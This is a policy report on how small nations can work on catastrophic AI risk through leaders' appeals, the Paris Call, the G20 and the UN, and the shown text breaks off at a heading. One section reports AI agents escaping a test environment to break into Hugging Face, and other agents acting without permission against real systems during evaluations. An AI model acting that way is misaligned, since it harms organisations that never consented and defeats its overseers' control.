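# How a small nation can contribute to global cooperation on catastrophic risks from advanced AI

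## What a small nation has to work with

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers and some of these companies warn that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape their operators' control. These harms would cross borders, so other governments have a stake in preventing them but cannot do so by regulating their own industry. The European Union or Japan can offer or withhold access to a large market and pay for research on a large scale. A country of about five million people, such as Norway, New Zealand or Costa Rica, can do neither alone. But small states have other means of influence, which they used in earlier decades to shape arms control, the law of weapons and climate law.

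### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists its main sources as meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Nobody knows how likely such harm is. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's personal estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, was more guarded, warning in July 2026 that there was no guarantee against catastrophic harm, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer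 robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarised a second UN science report, from September, as warning of a slight but real potential for such harm.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where a general-purpose model is one that can do many unrelated tasks. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers use training computation as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, treats a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold and conclude that neither France nor Canada hosts a frontier developer, because the best-known firms there, Mistral AI and Cohere, fall below it on estimated computing power.

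Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues use it more broadly, for any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Their twenty cases range from the European Union to Kenya and Nigeria.

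In this report, a small nation is a country with a small population and no company or laboratory that builds frontier models. It is in the same position as the middle powers but has much less influence, so only some research findings about middle powers apply to it.

The findings about position apply in full here too. Schwab and colleagues write that each of these states "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions are legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated. Brazil has not imposed such a requirement, and a country with a fortieth of its population is unlikely to impose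 one alone and be obeyed. Schwab and colleagues conclude that such states, acting individually, cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories but can build the operational machinery around them. Small nations can contribute to this work because testing methods and reporting formats require expertise more than size.

Findings that depend on market size, or on neighbours copying a regional rule-maker's laws, do not carry over to a small nation. Miailhe proposes that middle powers pool computing budgets and research institutes in a shared programme, which some call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. A small nation could join such a programme, but its money would not determine whether the programme was created. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development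 and concentrate on governing how AI is deployed. That may be sound advice for a country of 80 million, but deployment rules in a country of five million would protect only those five million people and barely reduce the global danger.

### Who holds the computing power

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of the industry to count because it comes from specialised chips that firms buy and ship. Most published figures trace back to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, and they differ because they are based on counts of different things.

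Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest figures by location, based on customs records. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An older count, from May 2025, measured the performance of large clusters of AI chips and put about three-quarters of it in the United States and 15 percent in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses assumed shares for 2031.

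| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | within the remainder | 29%, including China | Epoch AI |
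| AI compute by owner, assumed for 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16%, of which Europe 5% | Europe 2031 |

The figures for "everyone else" in the first three rows, and the American share in the last, were calculated by subtraction. The drop in China's share between the second row and the first reflects a change of method and does not show that China lost ground. Newspapers still repeat a split of 75 percent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union, as Miailhe does without giving a source. The American and Chinese shares match the 2025 count, while the European share matches the Europe 2031 figure, which is an assumption.

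China's share is the least certain number in the table. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

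These doubts do not change the position of a small nation, which shares roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute with well over a hundred other countries. Hosting data centres may not help it much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. A company abroad may control the model even though the host government controls the land and the power supply.

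Further up the supply chain, the industry narrows to a few firms, some of them in smaller places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip inside them. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

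In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer over many steps with little supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the agents had no legitimate reason to reach the open internet from a closed research environment, let alone Hugging Face's live servers. The institute classes the episode as unauthorised acquisition of resources and as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues something other than what its developers intended. OpenAI engaged two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved. METR said explicitly that it would answer a specific set of questions and would not fully investigate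 the causes.

Schwab and colleagues report that in the same month, the developer Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The British institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These tests are meant to find the limits of what a model can do, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But the events show that a test in one organisation can do damage in another that never agreed to take part. The second organisation could as easily be a hospital or a ministry in a country with no AI industry.

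The incidents changed AI diplomacy within weeks. A researcher at Anthropic resigned in protest at what he saw as the industry's disregard for the danger, and days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on industry and government to pace frontier development. Leaders of more than 20 countries joined a Finnish–Norwegian call for binding safety measures. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification (ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it) and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

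### Where the United States and China stand

The day before, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence" from then on, as Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports. The new name could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while American officials now use it for AI in general. In the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put the position more mildly. He said that the United States opposed a global regulatory body, that governments should develop their own expertise, and that international cooperation should concentrate on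 sharing best practices.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the same meeting for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this a few days later, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This position is more favourable to a small nation than the American one, but it has not committed China to much. Neither China nor the United States signed the call by the 20-odd leaders.

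While the US and China disagreed in public about global rules, they were negotiating a private channel for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in a proposal that left out chip export controls. By China's account, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides then set up an AI dialogue under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng within their existing trade talks, and held the first session immediately. The White House and the Chinese State Council each confirmed the result in a statement after the summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that one refers to super intelligence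 and the other to AI. Both commit the countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another session in or by November, and set up a bilateral channel for incidents.

In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

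Three days later Bessent announced a second understanding, which Trump and Xi had reached at a meeting in Shenzhen. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders want AI regulation. That claim is third-hand and hard to reconcile with his speech two months earlier.

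The two AI powers will talk to each other about accidents and weapons, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. While their channel works, they don't need a small nation to bring them together. A small nation could still help with the technical work of deciding which events deserve an alert and how one government could check another's claim about a model. A bilateral channel also doesn't warn third countries, whose servers may be the ones under attack.

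### What a small nation can put in

Every small nation that belongs to the United Nations has a vote in the General Assembly that counts as much as China's. The Assembly can vote to create bodies, commission reports and put a subject on the agenda, but it cannot oblige the United States to do anything.

Other assets are less evenly spread. Some small countries have a city where both American and Chinese delegations are willing to meet, which takes good relations with both governments and a record of discretion. Such a venue is useful for larger gatherings and for track-two diplomacy, the unofficial talks in which scientists and former officials from rival countries try out ideas that their governments cannot yet voice. The American and Chinese leaders evidently do not need one for their own meetings, which took place this autumn in Washington and Shenzhen. Countries with a good venue often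 also have diplomatic skill, which includes the ability to draft a text that forty governments can sign and to keep the same capable person on an issue for a decade.

Scientists may be a small nation's most flexible asset, since a good test or a sound proof is equally useful wherever it is produced. Singapore has gone furthest in this direction. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that its minister Josephine Teo, who spoke about Singapore's position as a small state, shared a panel in February 2026 with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of the British institute. Singapore, with about six million people, is close to the size considered here, but it is unusually rich and well staffed, so a poorer country could not simply copy it.

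A small nation can gain some of the market power it lacks by joining a trading bloc. Finland, Denmark and Ireland vote on EU law as members. Norway, which is in the single market but not the EU, has to apply much of that law without a vote on it.

Finally, a few countries control a supply-chain chokepoint, meaning a product that AI development needs and very few suppliers can provide. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that such positions give countries leverage far beyond their diplomatic weight. Her leading example is the Dutch company ASML, but the Netherlands has some 18 million people, and hardly any country of five million has anything comparable. Her example of optical components for advanced AI chips is more relevant to small countries. These components come from specialised firms in France, Israel, the United States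 and Sweden, none of which covers the whole chain. Liu wants countries with such niches to form small coalitions and bargain together to protect themselves from coercion and monopoly. She does not propose using the same leverage to prevent catastrophes. Using leverage can also weaken it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

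### Five tests of realism

A government with a handful of AI specialists cannot try everything, so it needs a way to compare options as different as a treaty campaign and a research grant. Five tests cover most of what it needs to compare.

For a small nation, the staff time and political risk an initiative involves often matter more than the money. A small foreign ministry may have only two or three people who understand both AI and negotiation, so a campaign that occupies them for three years uses up the country's capacity for such work. Even an initiative that costs almost nothing to announce can anger a government that the country depends on for defence or access to AI services.

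The second test is whether the AI powers must consent. A binding limit on training frontier models is worth little unless both the United States and China sign it. A private meeting needs only their tolerance, and published research does not need even that. After Trump's speech, options that depend on an American signature are much less promising, though still possible, given how quickly the same administration agreed to a channel with China. Companies can withhold consent too. According to Schwab and colleagues, the think tank Chatham House counts private control of data about what models can do among the main obstacles to global coordination.

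Another consideration is whether small states have succeeded at something similar before. Miailhe offers the protection of the ozone layer as an encouraging precedent. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and supplied only definitions and a forum for comparing data. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments adopted the binding Montreal Protocol. This precedent is weaker evidence for AI because the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, supported the protocol, and efforts on AI currently lack such support.

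Whether a contribution would take effect in time is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much time there is. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow roughly twentyfold in two and a half years, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. But Chatham House expects serious coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where there are institutions to build on. If that is right, slow preparation can still pay off, provided it is ready when the crisis comes.

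The last test is what this country would add that others would not. By Miailhe's count, eight members already work together in the network of AI safety institutes. A ninth that repeated their tests would contribute little, but the same budget spent on a question they have neglected might contribute a good deal. Governments can easily forget this test because they get credit at home for taking part, whether or not they make a difference. Some of the options that do best on the other four tests do worse on this one, because anything cheap, quick and possible without anyone's permission is also open to every other small nation, and some of them will have started already.

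## Launching an initiative among national leaders

Finland and Norway, with about five and a half million people each, were among the first to launch such an initiative. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that twenty other leaders had already signed. National leaders can contact each other directly and at almost no cost. Once they have signed a common text, they form a group that can meet, commission expert work and perhaps negotiate. By early December, this group had met online and announced the expert work.

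### What the leaders asked for

The appeal is about two pages long and contains three demands. The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to a model to judge its risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. They want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution for AI.

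The leaders ask companies to make testing mandatory, but they do not ask governments to require it by law. Without a requirement from an outside authority, a company could make testing compulsory for its own staff and drop the rule a year later. A duty to test before release would also not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. Rules on how a company isolates a model during development might have prevented it. The safety protocols could include such rules, but the leaders did not specify this.

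The institution would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Common standards would presumably cover how to test a model and report the results. Enabling verification is less work than carrying it out, since the institution could approve methods or inspectors and leave the checking to others.

Convening states is the institution's most unusual function and the hardest to make work. The institution could call a meeting only after a model was reported to have reached a capability threshold, which is a defined level of ability, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without human help. Governments would first have to agree on the threshold and on a test for it. Someone would then have to run the test on a model that may still be secret, and the developer or its government would have to report the result. The leaders specified the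 meeting but left these earlier steps open. American and Chinese companies hold most of the information those steps require, and neither country's government signed.

Some news reports described the institution as stronger than it is in the text. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that it would set binding standards and carry out inspections. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, reproduce a news agency summary in which it would summon states that cross the limits. In the original wording, models, not states, would reach a threshold, and the states would only meet. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports more accurately that the leaders created no UN agency, technical thresholds or mandatory testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate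 all of these later.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred a body of that kind, within the UN, but he told Politico that he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. A government can sign a promise to "explore" an institution without deciding what it wants. This makes signatures easier to collect, but the other signatories learn less about what that government would accept.

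### Who signed and who stayed out

The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and two Finns, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Several press counts are wrong. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports leaders of more than 20 countries, and DCNews reports 22 states. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, which matches the list if one counts Finland twice.

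Ten of the 20 countries have fewer than ten million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates has roughly eleven million. The other nine are Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, which is a slightly weaker commitment than a leader's signature.

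The list is geographically broad for an appeal put together by two Nordic governments. It includes two African countries, three from the Middle East and one from Central Asia, though none from Latin America. The second demand may have helped, since it would give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and the leaders also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Some likely supporters are missing, including Sweden, the only Nordic country not on the list, and New Zealand and Costa Rica, both small countries active in disarmament and climate diplomacy.

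The absence of the United States and China matters most. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, India and Poland also stayed out at the launch. Of the Group of Seven (G7), only Canada and Germany signed. Most of the supporters were therefore countries that buy AI services from abroad, as the Wall Street Journal noted in a report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. Many analysts cited there think that a global standards body will achieve little without American and Chinese backing.

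The appeal remained open for signature. Leaders from 31 countries took part in the follow-up meeting in October, so at least eleven countries outside the first list, including Romania, were interested enough to attend. Their attendance does not show that they signed the appeal.

### How two governments put it together

Støre told the newspaper VG that he acted because people inside the AI companies had expressed concern about their own systems. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's press release, gives the same reason, citing recent warnings from researchers and from the heads of the largest American AI companies. A small country is easy to dismiss when it calls an industry dangerous on its own authority, so it helped that the two governments could cite the industry's own executives.

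Leaders did much of the recruiting by text message. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. Støre also spent a day in meetings with Carney in Ottawa. Stubb and Støre are both former foreign ministers and have known many of their counterparts for years, which gives them access that a larger budget would not buy. A country of the same size with a newly elected leader, or with poor relations with its neighbours, could copy the initiative's text more easily than it could recruit other leaders this quickly.

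They released the appeal on the Monday that opened the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches. Trump was due to speak on Tuesday, the Security Council to discuss AI on Wednesday, and Trump to receive Xi in Washington on Thursday. On Monday evening, Stubb and Støre discussed the appeal on stage in New York. Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway* (2026) lists the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria as host. CNN broadcast highlights the following Sunday. The timing got the appeal attention that a statement from Oslo or Helsinki would hardly have received in an ordinary week. The appeal did not win over Trump, who rejected global control of AI on Tuesday.

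The political risk was modest because the leaders named no country or company and did not call for AI research to stop or slow down. Støre did say separately that development must keep to a pace at which people stay in control. The American government does not seem to have treated the leaders as opponents. Seven weeks later, its treasury secretary joined a meeting in Paris on the same subject, in which the leaders of Finland and Norway also took part.

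Other leaders were also pursuing international cooperation on AI. Carney had proposed a global body for "technological stability", and at about the time of his exchange with Støre, he discussed AI rules in person with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Macron's government was pressing the Security Council to take up AI and security. The Council meeting that week would probably have happened without the appeal, so it is hard to credit the appeal for it.

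### From the appeal to the Paris declaration

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal. An online meeting followed on 28 October, after which Støre said participants agreed that governments could not ignore the warnings about potential risks. Cotidianul, drawing on the Norwegian government's website, reports that experts from interested countries would study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Its report mentions no deadline for their work.

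Each new member brings its own concerns to the initiative. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered to share expertise, particularly in thematic groups, as Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports. His main examples of misuse were cyber threats and disinformation, and his ministry added military uses of AI. The September text mentions neither disinformation nor military uses. Experts who have to cover disinformation, weapons and frontier models at once will have less time for the thresholds that the original signatories left undefined.

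On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes his summary of the three priorities: better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did executives of seven companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

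The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call on AI safety and security. Seven companies attended, but ten signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list of signatories, which NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) attributes to the Canadian prime minister's office, also includes four research and civil-society organisations and six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone attended but are not on the list, and neither is the United States.

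The companies agreed to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, to build in ways to shut the models down, and to strengthen internal oversight. All signatories agreed to develop a common evaluation framework that builds on the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators are to look in particular at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Governments are to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

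| | Finnish–Norwegian appeal, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| States on the first list | 20, plus the European Commission | 6 |
| States with under ten million people | 10 | 3 |
| Companies | none | 10 |
| Evaluation of models | companies should make testing before release mandatory and admit outside evaluators | developers will let outside experts evaluate models; signatories will publish non-sensitive results |
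| Serious incidents | governments should share reports | signatories will strengthen warnings and reporting |
| Liability | not mentioned | governments will clarify it |
| New international arrangements | UN members should explore an institution | signatories will study a cooperation mechanism |

Neither text is binding, and Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement on Paris contains no timetable or sanctions. But the Paris text is more useful in one respect, because journalists, courts and employees can hold a company to its promise to publish known risks, while the September signatories mostly made demands of others.

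Macron's office presented the declaration as the first in which AI companies commit themselves to promoting a coordinated international response. That claim depends on its narrow wording, because sixteen companies had already made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, none of which is on the Paris list. Most of the ten Paris companies do not build frontier models. The two that clearly do, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already told the Security Council that they wanted international standards.

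ABC Color traces the Paris meeting to contacts between governments and companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, three months before the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, so it would be wrong to credit Finland and Norway with the declaration. However, all five states that signed it alongside France had backed the appeal, and three of them have fewer than ten million people. France could offer companies a meeting with several heads of government, which Finland and Norway would have found harder. The two Nordic countries had gathered more than three times as many states as signed in Paris, but behind a less demanding text.

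### Britain's plan for the G20

Støre had hoped from the start that larger governments would take over the matter. He told Politico that he would be glad if the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, took it up, because both are more focused than the UN. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency, which runs through 2027. After the Paris meeting, Burnham's government repeated that it would put AI at the forefront of its presidency and work on international standards.

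The language had changed somewhat by 4 December, when The National reported that Britain wanted to use the presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and that Burnham would outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later that month. The phrase suggests that he does not expect every member to join. The G20 decides by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so a text that all members accept is likely to be weak. A stronger text would have to come from a smaller group inside the G20, perhaps with states outside it.

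The move to the G20 is a mixed result for small nations, because a small country that gets larger ones to adopt its subject may then be left out of the negotiations. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, all on the September list, are G20 members, as is the European Union. None of the ten small signatories is a member in its own right. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Latvia have some say through the EU's seat, but Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Singapore can attend only if the presidency invites them.

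Even within the club, agreement will not be easy. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Other British efforts are even less binding. On the day of The National's report, King Charles III presented a set of accountability principles to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Amazon and other companies, several of which were not on the Paris list. The principles were not designed to shape future regulation.

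### The case for demanding laws instead

A presenter at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He more or less conceded that it might not change much, replying that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. Critics of the appeal disagree that governments have so little choice.

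The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed the calls made at the UN that week but wanted governments to act at once. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the response by the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, set out four measures for every country. Governments should license AI systems before development and again before release, and only if the company can guarantee that the system is safe and controllable. They should make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant. They should halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. They should bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

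Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In his view, governments are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He argued that the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against computer intrusion, and that the prospect of prison terms or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

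These objections are stronger for some signatories than for others. The European Commission can enforce EU law against a company that wants to sell in Europe, and Germany and Spain have large markets and votes on that law. When their leaders sign an appeal for mandatory testing, it is fair to ask why they do not require it themselves. Iceland and Moldova have no such leverage, and a halt to self-improvement research means little in countries where nobody does it. For them, Aguirre's list consists mainly of things to ask larger countries to do.

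Governments can both sign an appeal and pass laws, but signing can become a substitute for legislating. Leaders got publicity for signing in September, but the text doesn't require them to do anything by a given date, so an independent observer could not tell afterwards which of them had kept their word. Støre and Stubb could have reduced this problem by asking each government to name one measure it would take at home within a year. They would probably have got fewer signatures, but fifteen countries with such promises might still have achieved more than twenty without them, because the promises would have reduced some risk even if no institution was ever created.

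### Preparing for the next crisis

The best argument for the initiative is that it could be useful in a crisis, whatever it achieves in normal years. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published six months before the appeal, argued that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. With many kinds of regulation, the burden in quiet times falls on a few powerful companies and states, which resist it, while the benefits are uncertain and spread over everyone. A disaster makes the benefits obvious and resistance embarrassing, but only for a while. Governments under pressure to act quickly tend to take up existing proposals, so a small country with a text and supporters ready can have far more influence than its size would suggest.

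The ozone treaties, with their early framework convention, fit this account, but nuclear safety is a closer parallel. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents with effects across borders. The drafters could start from reporting guidelines the IAEA had issued the year before. Both the Soviet Union and the United States signed the convention.

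The summer of 2026 tested the theory on a small scale, with mixed results. After the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents, twenty countries signed a text that few of them would have bothered to sign a year earlier, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings. But the American government became no more willing to accept global rules. The shock may have been too small, because nobody died. The theory may also underestimate how far a government will go to protect an industry that its stock market and its rivalry with China depend on.

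Another weakness of the theory is that it needs a catastrophe to succeed, when the initiative exists to prevent them. Such a strategy is acceptable only if the first catastrophe is small enough to recover from. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week might serve as a warning, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions before governments met to discuss a response. Preparing for a crisis is therefore a reasonable second line of work for a small nation, but it cannot replace efforts to reduce the risk beforehand.

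If the September text is meant as preparation, it is not yet good enough. The IAEA's guidelines were useful in 1986 because they dealt with practical matters such as which events to report and what information to pass on. A few diplomats could reproduce Stubb and Støre's principles in a weekend. After a serious incident, governments would need to know who can call a meeting, which test result or event justifies one, what a developer must disclose, and how to share details without teaching attackers to repeat the attack.

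The experts announced in October could work on these questions, and a small country can contribute more by joining that work than by launching another appeal. It could assign two officials to one problem, such as what level of cyber capability should prompt governments to meet, until they produce a draft that others can use. They would not need American or Chinese consent to write it, but they would have to keep working on it after the leaders had moved on to other subjects.

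## Working through the United Nations

The Finnish–Norwegian appeal called on UN members to explore a new institution for AI. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference on governing it, and small countries have done much of the work on both. Costa Rica and Spain drafted the mandate, Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first conference, and an ambassador from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 60,000 people, will co-chair the second. Few other options give small countries as much formal authority. But governments can ignore most of what the UN agrees, and many of its members have so far cared more about getting access to AI than about preventing catastrophes.

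### How the General Assembly decides

Any of the 193 member states can submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly. The state then looks for co-sponsors, preferably from several continents, because other delegations will treat a draft with only Nordic sponsors as a Nordic project. An ordinary resolution passes if more states vote for it than against it. Recommendations on peace and security, and on a few other subjects, need two-thirds of the votes cast.

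Countries do much of their bargaining in groups. Five regional groups share out UN posts among their members. EU countries usually take a common position, and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, often negotiates through one spokesperson. A mission with few staff saves work by relying on its group, but it has to persuade the group first if it wants something unusual.

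When a subject concerns everyone, the president of the General Assembly usually asks two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead the negotiation as co-facilitators. They chair the meetings and write the drafts. The job suits a small country because it depends more on patience and trust than on power, but co-facilitators have to be even-handed, so they cannot campaign openly for their own governments' positions.

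Most negotiations of this kind aim for consensus, which means that the Assembly adopts the text without a vote because no government objects strongly enough to demand one. Governments find it awkward to disown a text they let through, even one they dislike, but each can ask for changes in return for not demanding a vote. Sponsors willing to hold a vote can keep a stronger text and pass it over American or Chinese opposition. The losing side will then feel free to ignore the result, which is a serious drawback when that side hosts the AI companies concerned.

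### How Costa Rica and Spain drafted the 2025 resolution

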